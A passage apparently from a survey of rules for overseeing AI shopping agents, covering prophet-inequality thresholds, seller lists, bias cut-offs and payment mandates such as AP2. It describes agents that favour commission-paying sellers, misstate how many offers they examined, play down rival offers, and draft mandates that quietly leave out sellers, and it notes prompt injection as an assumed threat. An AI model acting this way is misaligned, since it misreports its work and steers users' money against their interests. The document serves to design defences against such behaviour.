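For example, suppose the agent can choose among four laptops worth 20, 60, 95 and 70 to the firm, listed from the agent's most preferred to its least. If the firm sets a flat threshold of 50, the agent proposes the laptop worth 60, because it prefers that one to the others that qualify. A gambler who sees prizes with these values in the same order and takes the first one worth at least 50 also gets 60. The firm gets this result without seeing the agent's ranking.

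In the usual gambling problem, the order of the prizes doesn't depend on how large they turn out to be, but an agent's ranking can depend on their size, because the agent may prefer the laptops that are worst for the firm. The user therefore needs a rule that works even if an opponent sees every prize and then chooses their order to hurt the gambler.

The gambler's bad case also applies here. Suppose offer A is always available and worth $10 to the firm, offer B is worth $1,000 with probability 1/100, and the agent prefers A. The firm expects $10 whether it permits A or bans it, compared with a first-best of $19.90. Accepting A at random helped in the original laptop example, but it helps here only if the agent gains a reasonable amount from B. If the agent gains 9 from A and 0.01 from B, the firm must refuse A nearly every time before the agent does better by proposing B. Bechtel and Dughmi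 (2020) confirm in *Delegated Stochastic Probing* that random rules can't guarantee more than half of the first-best either.

### Why the median guarantees half

Let θ be the median value of the best offer, so that the best offer is worth more than θ half the time. The user accepts any offer worth at least θ. An offer's *excess* is the amount by which it beats θ, or zero if it is worth less than θ. Let S be the expected sum of the excesses of all the offers.

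The best offer is worth at most θ plus its own excess, and so at most θ plus everyone's excess. On average, then,

first-best ≤ θ + S.

The user's gain has two parts. Half the time, at least one offer passes and the user gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2. The rest comes from the excesses. The agent can waste a large excess by proposing a worse offer that also passes, but it can't do so if only one offer passes. For any given offer, the chance that all the others fail is at least the chance that every offer fails, which is 1/2. Because the offers are independent, this chance doesn't depend on how good the given offer is. The user therefore collects each excess at least half the time, which contributes at least S/2. Adding the two parts gives

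user's gain ≥ θ/2 + S/2 ≥ half of the first-best.

This argument doesn't use the agent's ranking, so the user doesn't need to know it. But the guarantee does require the agent to propose a permitted offer whenever it has one. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* that an agent with nothing to gain from a purchase may propose nothing under any rule, which leaves the user with no guarantee.

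The argument also assumes that no offer is worth less than zero. A user can meet this condition by assigning a value of zero to any offer that is worse than not buying, since they would refuse it anyway.

### Ties at the median

The proof requires the probability that some offer passes to be exactly one half, and sometimes no threshold achieves this. Suppose offer A is always available and worth 10, and offer B is worth 100 and available with probability 0.4. The best offer is worth 10 with probability 0.6, so its median value is 10. Some offer always passes if the firm accepts offers worth *at least* 10, but only 40% of the time if it requires *more than* 10.

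Kleinberg and Kleinberg handle this by imagining a user who picks one of the two rules at random, with odds that bring the overall chance to one half. The proof then applies to this mixture. The mixture's gain is an average of the two rules' gains, so the better rule must also give at least half of the first-best, and the user can adopt it alone. Here, "at least 10" lets the agent propose A and yields 10, while "more than 10" yields 40. The first-best is 46, so choosing "at least 10" would leave the firm with 22% of it.

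Abdi and colleagues avoid the problem with a different threshold. If p is the chance that something passes, then by the argument above the user gets at least pθ + (1 − p)S. They choose θ so that it equals S. The user then gets at least θ, and the first-best is at most 2θ, whatever p is. In the example, this *balanced* threshold solves 0.4 × (100 − θ) = θ, which gives about 28.6. It clearly excludes A, and the firm gets its 40.

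Other thresholds give the same guarantee. *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gambler can secure half by setting the threshold at the median, at half of the average best prize, or anywhere in between. The bound pθ + (1 − p)S gives the same result for a user with an agent. Half of the average best offer may be the easiest threshold to use, because a firm that has searched thoroughly in the past can average the best offers from those searches and halve the result, without knowing anything else about the distribution.

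### When a common factor moves every offer

How much a minimum standard can guarantee depends heavily on whether the offers' values are independent. Suppose one unknown factor, such as an exchange rate, multiplies the value of every laptop on sale. Correa and colleagues show that a gambler who can't observe the factor can't in general guarantee more than 1/n of the prophet's reward with n prizes, which the gambler could get by choosing a prize blindly. The same limit applies to a user, because an agent might rank sellers in a fixed order and present their offers the way the gambler sees prizes.

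This result need not apply to a firm that can observe the factor. Once the firm knows the exchange rate, the remaining uncertainty about each laptop may well be independent of the uncertainty about the others. This is another reason to tie a threshold to a published index.

### Better guarantees for an agent with an unrelated ranking

The user can secure half against an agent that may like whatever the user dislikes. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove a higher guarantee when u and v are independent.

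| Conditions | Rule | Guaranteed share of the first-best |
|---|---|---|
| Offers are independent of one another | Flat threshold | 0.5 |
| Also, offers come from one distribution, u is unrelated to v, and neither has lumps | Flat threshold | 1 − 1/e, about 0.632 |
| Also, the user can see u | Threshold that varies with u | 0.745 × (1 − 6/n) |

For the middle row, the user sets the threshold so that at least one of the n offers passes with probability 1 − 1/e. Since the agent's ranking is unrelated to v, its proposal is as good as a random draw from the offers that pass. For any level y, we compare the probability that this purchase is worth more than y with the probability that the best offer is.

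- If y is below the threshold, every purchase is worth more than y. The user makes a purchase with probability 0.632, and the best offer exceeds y with probability at most 1.
- If y is above the threshold, the chance that a purchase exceeds y is 0.632 times the share of passing offers that do. A single offer passes with probability slightly below 1/n, so that share is more than n times the chance that a single offer exceeds y. In turn, n times that chance is at least the chance that the best of n offers exceeds y.

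So at every level, the user's chance is at least 0.632 times the chance for the best offer, which means the same bound holds for the averages.

In the last row, the user is stricter with offers that the agent likes more. The rule accepts an offer if its v is in the top z/n of the distribution, where z rises from 0 for the offers the agent likes most to n for the ones it likes least. Kleinberg and Kleinberg compare this to a gambler who lowers their standard as the prizes run out, except that here the standard depends on the agent's gain instead of time. The factor 1 − 6/n makes the guarantee weak for short searches. The guarantee exceeds 0.632 only with about 40 or more offers, and there is no guarantee with six or fewer.

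A user who knows the distribution can do at least as well by using the best rule for it. The first two guarantees therefore also hold for the best flat threshold, and the third also holds for the optimal r(u).

### Why the guarantees can't be higher

The example with A and B used two kinds of offer, but Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that half is also the limit when all offers come from the same distribution. Suppose the agent holds 100 offers. Nearly all are worth about $1 to the user, but one in 100,000 is worth $1,000, and the agent prefers every ordinary offer to a rare one. A rare offer turns up in about one search in a thousand, so it adds an average of $1 to the first-best, for a total of about $2. If the user permits ordinary offers, the agent picks one even when it also has a rare one, and the user gets about $1. If the user bans them, the user gets about $1 from the rare ones. Permitting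 only a few of the ordinary offers adds less than a cent, and seeing u doesn't help.

The limit of 1 − 1/e comes from a similar example, except that the agent's ranking is unrelated to v and the user can't see it. Ordinary offers are again worth about $1, and the rare ones add $1.39 to the first-best, which makes $2.39. The user permits the rare offers and chooses how many of the ordinary ones to permit as well. If k permitted offers turn up on average, the user gets approximately

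(1 − e^(−k)) × (1 + 1.39/k).

If the user permits every offer, the agent nearly always picks an ordinary one, and the yield is $1. Permitting only the rare offers raises the yield to just $1.39, because the user then nearly always ends up with nothing. The best compromise, k = 1, yields $1.51, or 63% of the first-best.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg base the 0.745 limit on an older result that no gambler can guarantee more than this with prizes from a single distribution. If a user could do better, the gambler could too. The gambler would draw n random numbers, sort them from highest to lowest, assign them to the prizes in order of arrival, and treat them as the agent's gains. The gambler would then use the user's rule to decide when to stop.

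### Ten offers

These limits come from distributions with rare jackpots. In a more ordinary market, a threshold picked for its guarantee may be a poor choice.

Suppose the agent holds ten offers, each with v equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its ranking is unrelated to v. The best of the ten is worth 10/11 on average, or 0.91. With a flat threshold t, the user gets

(1 + t)/2 × (1 − t^10),

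where the first factor is the average value of a purchase and the second is the chance of making one. The last column of the table shows what happens with a hostile agent, which always proposes the permitted offer that is worth least to the user. All the figures are arithmetic.

| Rule | Threshold | Unrelated ranking | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Half of the average best offer | 0.455 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
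| Balanced threshold | 0.642 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Best flat threshold for an unrelated ranking | 0.725 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Threshold for the 1 − 1/e guarantee | 0.905 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median of the best offer | 0.933 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With an unrelated ranking, the median threshold does slightly worse than having no rule. It refuses everything half the time, and the offers it accepts aren't good enough to make up for that. It still meets its guarantee, since 0.48 is 53% of the first-best, and a hostile agent can hardly reduce that figure. But the thresholds in the middle of the table do better against both agents, so the median isn't a good choice here even as protection against a hostile agent. The best flat threshold against that agent is about 0.77, which yields 0.78.

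All five thresholds above zero lie between half of the average best offer and the median, so they all guarantee at least half of the first-best, and the guarantee is no reason to prefer 0.933 to 0.725. A very high threshold helps when a few offers are worth far more than the rest, but a user who knows that values are uniform can rule that out. If the user can also see u, the best varying threshold yields 0.85 with an unrelated ranking.

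If the firm doesn't know the distribution of offers, and knows only that the best offer has averaged 0.91 in past searches, it can set a threshold of half that, 0.455, and still get 0.73 on average. This seems to be the most practical use of the theorem.

### When the agent looked at fewer offers than the user thinks

Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the user and the agent agree on how many offers the agent will examine, and each threshold depends on that number. The next table keeps the uniform values and unrelated ranking and shows four thresholds when the agent has actually found ten offers and when it has found only two.

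| Threshold | Chosen as | Agent found ten | Agent found two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.905 | 1 − 1/e threshold for ten offers | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.725 | Best flat threshold for ten offers | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 0.607 | 1 − 1/e threshold for two offers | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 0.333 | Best flat threshold for two offers | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| – | First-best | 0.91 | 0.67 |

A user who sets a minimum of 0.905 for an agent that has looked at only two offers gets 0.17 on average, or 26% of the first-best. The theorem guarantees 63%, but only if the user calculates the minimum from the actual number of offers. An agent that claims to have compared ten offers after looking at two can cause this shortfall without favouring any seller.

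The opposite mistake does much less harm. A user who expects two offers and sets the threshold at 0.607 gets 0.80 if there are actually ten, more than the 0.60 they would get from the 1 − 1/e threshold meant for ten. So a user who is unsure how far the agent looked, and has no search log to check, should base the threshold on a low estimate of the number of offers.

### Sellers with known prices and uncertain stock

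So far in this section, checking sellers has been free and the user has known nothing about a particular seller in advance. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also study a case in which the user and the agent know what each seller's offer would be worth to each of them, but not whether the seller has the item in stock. Checking seller i costs c, and the seller has the item with probability p. The model subtracts the cost of every check from both the agent's gain and the user's.

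If the user searched in person, the best method would be one that Martin Weitzman published in 1979. It gives each seller a *priority index* z, which solves the same equation as the search threshold in the previous section, E[max(v − z, 0)] = c. For an item that is either in stock or not, this works out as

z = v − c/p.

The term c/p is the average cost of finding the item in stock, assuming there are many sellers like this one. The searcher checks sellers from the highest index to the lowest, buys from the first one with stock, and gives up when every remaining index is negative.

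The agent follows the same method with its own gain u in place of v, so it may check sellers in a different order. Here is an example with three sellers.

| Seller | v | Chance of stock | Cost of checking | User's index | u | Agent's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20% | 10 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 80% | 8 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 100% | 2 | 58 | 30 | 28 |

A user searching in person would check B and then, if necessary, C, for an expected gain of 67.6 after costs. The user would never check A, although its item is worth the most, because finding it in stock is too expensive. Without a rule, the agent checks A first and then C, and the user's expected gain is 56.4.

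Setting a minimum for v works badly here. A firm that demands a v of at least 90 permits only A and expects a gain of 10. Kleinberg and Kleinberg instead set a minimum for the user's index, which also accounts for cost and availability. A minimum index of 55 permits B and C. The agent goes straight to C, and the user expects a gain of 58, or 86% of the gain from searching in person.

They prove that some minimum index always secures at least half of that gain. The proof replaces each seller with a free prize, worth z if the item is in stock and nothing if it isn't. The prize is worth p × z = p × v − c on average, which is also the user's average gain from checking the seller and buying if the item is in stock. The agent checks permitted sellers in its own order and proposes the first item in stock, as a gambler takes the first prize above a threshold, so the median argument applies to the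 prizes.

If the agent can check only a limited number of sellers, the guarantee falls to ½ × (1 − 1/e), or about 0.316. An ideal searcher would use earlier results to decide whom to check next, while Kleinberg and Kleinberg's rule fixes a list of permitted sellers in advance. A well-chosen list preserves at least 1 − 1/e of the ideal searcher's gain, and the agent's bias may then reduce the remaining gain by up to half.

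The guarantee depends on each item being simply in stock or not. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) shows that when offers can take more values, no rule of this kind secures any fixed share. Suppose each of 100 sellers has a 1% chance of having a bargain worth $10,000 to the firm and nothing to the agent. Otherwise, the seller has a worthless item that pays the agent $2. Each check costs $1. A firm searching in person expects about $6,300. If it delegates and permits only bargains, the agent has no reason to look. If it permits the worthless items too, the agent proposes the first one it finds. At best, the firm can permit a worthless item from just one seller, which gives it an expected gain of about $99 (a 1% chance of $10,000, minus the $1 check).

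Bechtel and colleagues also consider an agent that pays nothing for its checks, as when a user pays an AI agent's whole usage bill. No fixed share is guaranteed there either, because the agent has no reason to economise on checks. But the user can again secure one by choosing, seller by seller, how the two sides split the cost of checking. Few users of a shopping agent could arrange that, although a large firm negotiating with an operator might.

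### Buying several things at once

A firm may want a bundle rather than a single item, and the agent may then choose the items it prefers itself. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, the user can take any two of three items. Two are safe and worth 1 each, and the third is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The agent prefers the safe items, so if the user accepts any pair, it always proposes those two and the user gets 2. If the user permits at most one safe item, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12, and the user's average rises to 4. The first-best average, from always taking the most valuable pair, is 4.75.

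For bundles, a good rule therefore limits the combinations as well as the value of each item. Bechtel and Dughmi showed that such rules can guarantee a quarter of the first-best when the limit on purchases is a matroid, a simple kind of limit such as "at most five items" or "at most one from each category". Abdi and colleagues raised this to one half, the same as for a single purchase. Budgets are harder because one expensive item can crowd out several cheap ones, and Bechtel and Dughmi's guarantee for a budget was about 0.086. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*, prove a guarantee of 0.414 for any limit under which every part of an allowed bundle is also allowed, budgets included, and show that no rule can guarantee more than about 0.481. A gambler facing limits this general can't secure any fixed share. As Hajiaghayi and Shin note, a 2025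 paper by Banihashem and colleagues was the first to prove that delegation can do better than gambling in this way. The agent sees every item before it proposes a bundle, while the gambler has to commit to each prize before seeing the next.

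## Rules written on seller, price and category alone

The thresholds in the last three sections require someone to work out v for each proposed offer. A payment system applying the rule while the user is away can read the seller, the price and the date, but it can't determine what a particular laptop is worth to a particular firm. The rule must then treat all offers with the same visible features alike, whether they are bargains or mistakes.

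In the earlier example of a favoured seller, holding that seller to a higher standard was worth $6.25 more per laptop than banning it. A payment system that receives only the seller's name can't apply that standard, so the firm has to ban the seller instead.

The loss is larger if every seller has both good and bad offers. If the visible features carry no information about v, a rule based on them can't raise the average value of a purchase. In the uniform example with ten offers on average, the user would expect 0 instead of the 0.694 from the best flat threshold.

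### What payment systems let a user fix in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. CMSWire's *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2* describes the original version, which had an Intent Mandate for the user's request and a Cart Mandate for the chosen items. Version 0.2 has a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay.

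According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the user's absence works as follows.

1. The agent drafts both mandates, including the limits on what it may do.
2. The user reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code rather than a language model. The approval produces a digital signature.
3. The agent shops, and the merchant signs a record of the proposed purchase.
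4. The merchant checks the purchase against the checkout mandate. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other payment details, checks it against the payment mandate, as does the card network if there is one. All of these checks must run in deterministic code.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines these limits, among others:

| Feature | What the user can fix | Who checks it |
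|---|---|---|
| Seller | A list of allowed merchants or payees | Merchant for the checkout, credential provider and network for the payment |
| Item | A list of acceptable product IDs, with a quantity | Merchant |
| Price | A maximum total and, optionally, a minimum | Credential provider and network |
| Repeat purchases | How often, how many times and a total budget | Credential provider and network |
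| Date | The earliest and latest dates for payment | Credential provider and network |

None of the standard limits covers product category or quality. One of the documentation's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit covers the $1,000, but the standard limits can express "close to the main stage" only as a list of acceptable ticket IDs. Developers can define new kinds of limit if they specify the data and the method of checking. A limit on quality would still need a source of information, and the merchant would be checking its own goods under the current division of work.

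The agent can't loosen a mandate after the user signs it. But the agent writes the draft, so it can leave out sellers it doesn't favour before the user sees anything. In one version of the system, the agent's operator also runs the approval screen and signs with its own key. This setup can still stop a misbehaving model from changing the limits, but it gives little protection against an operator that wants to favour a seller.

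Under AP2, an agent whose purchase fails a check receives a rejection and may try another purchase, but it doesn't have to. A signed mandate also helps the user commit to its rules, because the system will refuse a forbidden offer even if the user would now like to accept it. The commitment is only partial, since the user can sign a looser mandate when the agent returns without a purchase.

The designers of AP2 assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a website hijacks an agent, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Their answer to a poor choice of product is that the limits keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded". With a $200 maximum, for example, the user can lose up to $200 on something worthless. A threshold on v of $50 would instead guarantee a gain of at least $50 on every purchase. (Even a simple price limit depends on careful implementation.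 The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, which could mean about a hundred dollars or about one.)

Card networks offer similar controls. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* lets businesses capture the customer's consent and set spending limits for payments that agents start. According to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card safely*, consumers can also specify merchant categories and require real-time approval for some transactions, and Visa enforces the controls as transactions happen. Merchant categories are too coarse to stop an agent from favouring one electronics shop over another, though they might stop it from spending a laptop budget at a restaurant.

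Visa uses passkeys to confirm that the customer has agreed to a purchase instruction, and it ties the payment details to a registered agent, so the agent shouldn't be able to approve a new instruction by itself. Visa's developer page doesn't list the features that an instruction can restrict. One sample request in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) asks for size 10.5 running shoes under $150 with positive ratings. The guide presents the recorded request as a way to verify that the agent followed it. In the guide's basic process, however, the customer chooses from several options the agent shows, and so can judge quality directly.

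Checkout protocols mostly deal with a different part of the purchase. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), for instance, connects agents to merchants' catalogues and checkouts. AP2's guidance recommends that merchants add AP2 to UCP if they want agents to buy while the user is absent. TechInformed's *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments* reports that Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect accepts payments through UCP and three other protocols, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and has its own spending controls.

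Companies set approval limits for employees long before they had AI agents. A purchasing system might let a buyer spend up to $1,000 with approved suppliers and send anything larger to a manager. The software checks the amount and the supplier, and the manager judges whether the larger purchase is worthwhile. An agent without administrator access can't change the limit, but it may be able to avoid it by splitting a $2,700 order into three orders of $900. It may also choose the category on the order form. A total budget, like the one in AP2, makes splitting less useful.

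### When a price cap works as a threshold

A price cap is equivalent to a flat threshold if all offers are for the same good and differ only in price. If the good is worth w to the user, then v = w − price, so a cap of P accepts exactly the offers with v of at least w − P.

Suppose a firm wants one particular laptop model, worth $1,000 to it. Prices are equally likely to be anywhere between $900 and $1,100, and the agent finds ten offers on average. The firm's gain then ranges from −$100 to $100, as in the uniform example. The best flat threshold in that example was $56, so the best price cap here is $1,000 − $56 = $944. These are the firm's expected gains from two caps (arithmetic).

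| Price cap | Agent's ranking is unrelated to price | Agent prefers higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | $19 |
| $944 | $69 | $63 |

Setting the cap at what the laptop is worth rules out losses, but it gives up much of the possible gain. An agent on a percentage commission gives up the most, because it buys the most expensive laptop under the cap. The cap should apply to the total, including delivery, and AP2's price limit applies to the final payment.

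A single cap sets different minimum gains if the permitted goods are worth different amounts, so it isn't a flat threshold. If the firm would also take a larger laptop worth $1,400, a cap of $944 requires a gain of $56 on the first model and $456 on the second. To require $56 on both, the firm needs caps of $944 and $1,344. Under AP2, the user could sign a separate pair of mandates for each model, but would then have to rely on the agent to buy only one, or on a check by the payment companies to prevent a second purchase.

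### When a price cap fails

Now suppose the agent can choose among three laptops of different quality and prefers the worst one, perhaps because its seller pays the largest commission.

| Laptop | Worth to the firm | Price | Firm's gain | Agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $700 | $800 | −$100 | First |
| Mid-range | $1,000 | $900 | $100 | Second |
| High-end | $1,400 | $1,100 | $300 | Third |

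With a cap of $1,000, the agent buys the basic laptop and the firm loses $100. Raising the cap doesn't help, because the basic laptop is still available. Lowering it to $850 rules out the mid-range laptop but not the basic one, and a cap below $800 rules out all three. No price cap leaves the firm better off than buying nothing. With a threshold of $300 on v, however, the agent would buy the high-end laptop.

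A minimum price of $1,000 would also work here, because the better laptops cost more. It would stop working if the seller of the basic laptop raised its price to $1,000 or more, a problem covered in a later section.

Listing the acceptable products is safer. If the firm permits only the high-end model and caps the price at $1,150, it is again buying a standard good, and the agent only has to look for a low price and a seller with stock. But someone has to compare the models first, which may be the work that the firm wanted to delegate.

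A price cap is more useful if the agent chooses on quality and ignores price. In the ABxLab experiments, models that were given a user's main priority largely ignored everything else. A user who asks for the best laptop may therefore get an expensive one that is only slightly better, and a cap can prevent this.

### Choosing sellers without seeing their offers

*Simple Delegated Choice* models rules that can't refer to v, the user's gain from an option. The user permits or bans each option in advance, knowing only the distribution of v, which is random and never negative. The agent sees the actual value of v, and its own gain is v plus a fixed *bias* that the user knows. This bias gives the agent an extra reason to choose some options.

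In one example from Khodabakhsh and colleagues, a firm buys equipment on a specialist's advice. The firm's gain is quality minus price. The specialist cares only about quality, so the bias equals the price, and banning high-bias options amounts to capping the price. A cap works the same way for an agent that values quality as the user does and also earns a 5% commission. The agent's gain is quality + 0.05 × price, which equals v + 1.05 × price, where v is the user's gain (quality minus price), so the bias again rises with the price.

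To apply the model to a list of allowed sellers, suppose the agent chooses among three of them and their offers are independent.

| Seller | Firm's gain | Agent's bias | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Always $70 | $40 | $110 |
| Y | $100 or $20, equally likely | None | $100 or $20 |
| Z | $100 or $20, equally likely | None | $100 or $20 |

X is worth more to the firm on average than Y or Z, which are each worth $60, but the firm does better on average by removing X. If the firm permits all three, the agent always chooses X and the firm gets $70. If the firm removes X, the agent chooses the better of Y and Z. At least one of them has the $100 offer three times in four, so the firm expects 0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $20 = $80.

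The firm gains by removing its best seller, X, because the agent would otherwise choose X even when Y or Z makes a good offer. In this example, the list also gives the firm more than a flat threshold on v would. A threshold of $70 or less lets the agent choose X, and a higher one yields 0.75 × $100 = $75.

Several things have to be true for the removal to pay off (arithmetic).

- Y and Z must have good offers often enough. If each has one with probability q, removing X helps only if q is above about 39%.
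- Their good offers must come at different times. If Y and Z buy from the same wholesaler and always have good offers on the same days, the firm gets $60 without X.
- The agent must respond to v. If it always prefers Y to Z, whatever they offer, the firm again gets $60.

The last condition may not hold for some AI agents. A list of several sellers is useful when the agent can tell which of them has the best offer today. If the agent's ranking is fixed and every seller always has stock, the firm should list only the seller with the highest average v.

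### Why a list can't guarantee a share of the first-best

The earlier example, in which each of n sellers has a valuable offer with probability 1/n, shows why no fixed share of the first-best can be guaranteed. Khodabakhsh and colleagues give the sellers biases of 1, 2, 3 and so on, while no offer is worth as much as 1. Differences in bias therefore outweigh any difference in value, and the agent always picks the permitted seller with the largest bias. Whichever sellers the firm permits, it gets about 1/n, while the first-best never falls below about 0.63. With 100 sellers, the firm gets less than 2% of the first-best.

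The firm can always get at least 1/n of the first-best, though, by listing only the seller with the highest average offer. The best of n offers can't be worth more than all of them together, so at least one seller's average must be 1/n of the first-best or more.

Hajiaghayi and Shin call competing with the first-best "hopeless" in this model. A more realistic aim is to get close to the best possible *list*, but finding that list can be hard. With twenty sellers there are about a million possible lists, which a computer can check, but with fifty there are about 10^15. The firm can't judge the sellers one at a time either, because adding one to the list changes when the agent chooses the others.

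Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They start from a known hard problem, splitting a set of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals, and rewrite it as a choice of list. Each number becomes an option. The harm from permitting options grows in proportion to the total of their numbers, while the benefit grows more slowly. They set the probabilities so that the user's gain is highest when the permitted options add up to exactly half of the overall total. A quick way to find the best list would therefore also solve the splitting problem quickly.

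### How a simple cut-off gets a third of the best list

The user can avoid this search with the earlier policy of banning every option whose bias exceeds a cut-off. The user needs to try at most n cut-offs. The policy is guaranteed to yield at least a third of what the best list would, but this guarantee requires the options' values to be independent.

Let M be the largest bias on the best list. The agent gains at least M whatever the sellers offer, because it can always choose the seller with that bias. So if it chooses a seller with a smaller bias b, that seller's offer must be worth at least M − b to the user. Call M − b the *gap* and the rest of the offer's value the *surplus*. For example, if M is $60 and the agent chooses an unbiased seller's offer worth $100, the gap is $60 and the surplus is $40. Let D be the average gap and S the average surplus, so the best list yields S + D. The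 proof compares two cut-offs.

1. **A cut-off at M.** This permits every seller on the best list and perhaps some others. If one of the others draws the agent away, the agent must gain at least as much from it, and its bias is at most M. The user therefore loses at most the gap, and still gets at least S on average.
2. **A cut-off at M − D/2.** This bans the sellers with the largest biases, but it may still permit some that aren't on the best list. Because values are independent, the proof can replace these extra sellers with one fixed offer that is at least as bad for the user.
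   - If the fixed offer gives the agent at least M, the agent always gains M or more from a seller whose bias is at most M − D/2. The user then gets at least D/2.
   - If it gives the agent less than M, it never displaces a seller from the best list. The banned sellers had gaps below D/2, so the remaining ones account for at least D/2 of the average gap, and the user still gets that much.

For the best list, S + D is therefore at most the yield of the wide cut-off plus twice the yield of the narrow one, so the better cut-off yields at least a third of S + D.

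No better guarantee is possible. Khodabakhsh and colleagues give an example with five options in which the best list yields about 3% of the value of a rare good offer and no cut-off yields more than about 1%. The best list excludes two options that would distract the agent. A cut-off could exclude them only by also excluding every option with a larger bias.

The guarantee weakens if values are correlated, and the loss can grow with the number of rare combinations of values. The guarantee can also fail if the agent has an alternative that the user can't ban, such as a second payment card that the list doesn't cover, and the value of that alternative varies. A fixed value doesn't weaken the guarantee. With a varying value, the best cut-off may yield only about 1/n as much as the best list, but only when some options have a very small chance of being worth an enormous amount.

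### Easy to check, but who writes the list?

The main advantage of a seller list is that a computer can enforce it without judging quality. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks whose results are easy to verify, and so can be checked automatically, from tasks that require a trusted agent or expensive oversight. It is easy to verify that a seller is on a list, but often harder to verify that a laptop was a good buy. An auditor can also check a purchase against the list months later. Under AP2, the signed mandates and receipts record what the user allowed and what the agent bought.

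A list also leaves out sellers that nobody has assessed yet. Suppose a fourth seller joins the example with X, Y and Z. Its offers are like those of Y and Z, and the agent has no bias towards it. Adding it to the list of Y and Z would raise the firm's expected gain from $80 to $90. In this model the firm could safely add even an unbiased seller with a much lower average, because the agent would choose it only when its offer was at least as good as the others. The firm should therefore screen new sellers mainly for the agent's bias towards them.

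That advice is less safe in practice, because the model assumes that no offer is worth less than nothing and that the agent sees every offer's true value. A fraudulent seller breaks the first assumption and probably the second. A firm could allow new sellers only for small orders, to limit its loss from each one while it learns more about them.

Whoever writes the list can favour sellers without proposing a bad offer. If the agent drafts the mandate and prefers X, it can propose a list containing only X. The user sees a reputable seller with the best average record and has no obvious reason to object, even though the list lowers the user's expected value from $80 to $70. An operator could also charge sellers for a place on its default list. The signature proves that the user approved the names on the list, but it can't show which sellers the agent left out. The user can reduce this problem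 by getting the list from someone who doesn't earn commissions. In a company, the purchasing department could write it, but its staff may have favourites too, so the company would still have to check which sellers they leave out.

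## Inspecting offers, asking for several and using rival agents

A threshold requires someone to measure v for every proposed offer, but a seller list works even if nobody can. Many users are between these two cases. They may have evidence that the agent can hide but can't forge, or they may be able to check an offer by spending time or money. They may also be able to accept some offers at random, ask for a shortlist, or use a second agent. Each of these can work better than a permitted set alone, though some require more of the user than they first appear to.

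### Evidence the agent can hide but not forge

*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies an agent that can understate what an option is worth to the principal but can't overstate it. Its example is a tech firm whose hiring committee prefers sociable candidates. If the firm asks for certificates of coding skill, the committee can leave some out but can't invent them. A shopping agent is in a similar position if the user accepts only a seller's signed quote or an independent test result as evidence. The agent's own description doesn't qualify, because a language model can overstate the quality of any laptop.

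In this model the principal has to choose exactly one option. If the agent could lie freely, the principal would get an average option whatever procedure it used. When the agent can't overstate, the principal can allow some of the options and let the agent pick its favourite among them. The principal can allow more options as the documented values rise, but the agent's claims about its own gains can't affect the choice, since it can say anything about those.

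With two options, the best rule is a cutoff. The firm always allows option 2, and it allows option 1 only if the evidence shows that it's worth at least c. If u and v are unrelated, c is the average value of an option, because a firm that refuses option 1 gets option 2, which is worth that average.

Suppose a firm wants to buy one of two laptops, each equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100. If it lets the agent choose freely, it expects to get $50 of value. If it accepts only a laptop worth at least $50, it expects $56.25, counting no purchase as $0. If it sees both values and picks the better laptop, it expects $66.67.

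The cutoff ignores what option 2 is worth. If the firm also ruled out option 1 whenever the evidence showed option 2 to be better, an agent that wanted option 1 would hide some of the evidence for option 2.

If u and v are related, the firm should compare the two options only in the cases where the agent would actually choose option 1. The cutoff then solves

E[(c − v₂) × P(u₁ > u₂)] = 0,

where the probability depends on the values of both options. Goel and Hann-Caruthers work this out for normally distributed gains and find that the cutoff falls as the agent's interests move closer to the principal's. With a correlation of 0.5 between u and v, the cutoff is a third of a standard deviation below the average value, and with −0.5 it's a third above (arithmetic). For more than two options, they conjecture that a cutoff rule is still best but haven't proved it.

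A firm that can also buy nothing does better with a flat threshold. In the two-laptop example, a threshold of $33 yields $59. This threshold needs only the weaker kind of evidence, because understating a laptop's value can only get the laptop refused. A rule that refuses some offers while accepting worse ones is less safe. In an earlier example, a firm gained by refusing offers worth 10 and accepting offers worth 6, but an agent that can understate value would present the offers worth 10 as worth 6.

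AI assistants also understated offers in the ebook experiment, where success at selling sponsored books was associated with playing down the other books. A flat threshold gives the agent no extra reason to understate a better offer, since it could always leave that offer out.

### Paying to check one offer

In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) model a user who gets no free evidence. The agent sees what every option is worth to the user and may lie about it. The user can check any option, including those the agent didn't propose, at a known cost, and can also buy one without checking it.

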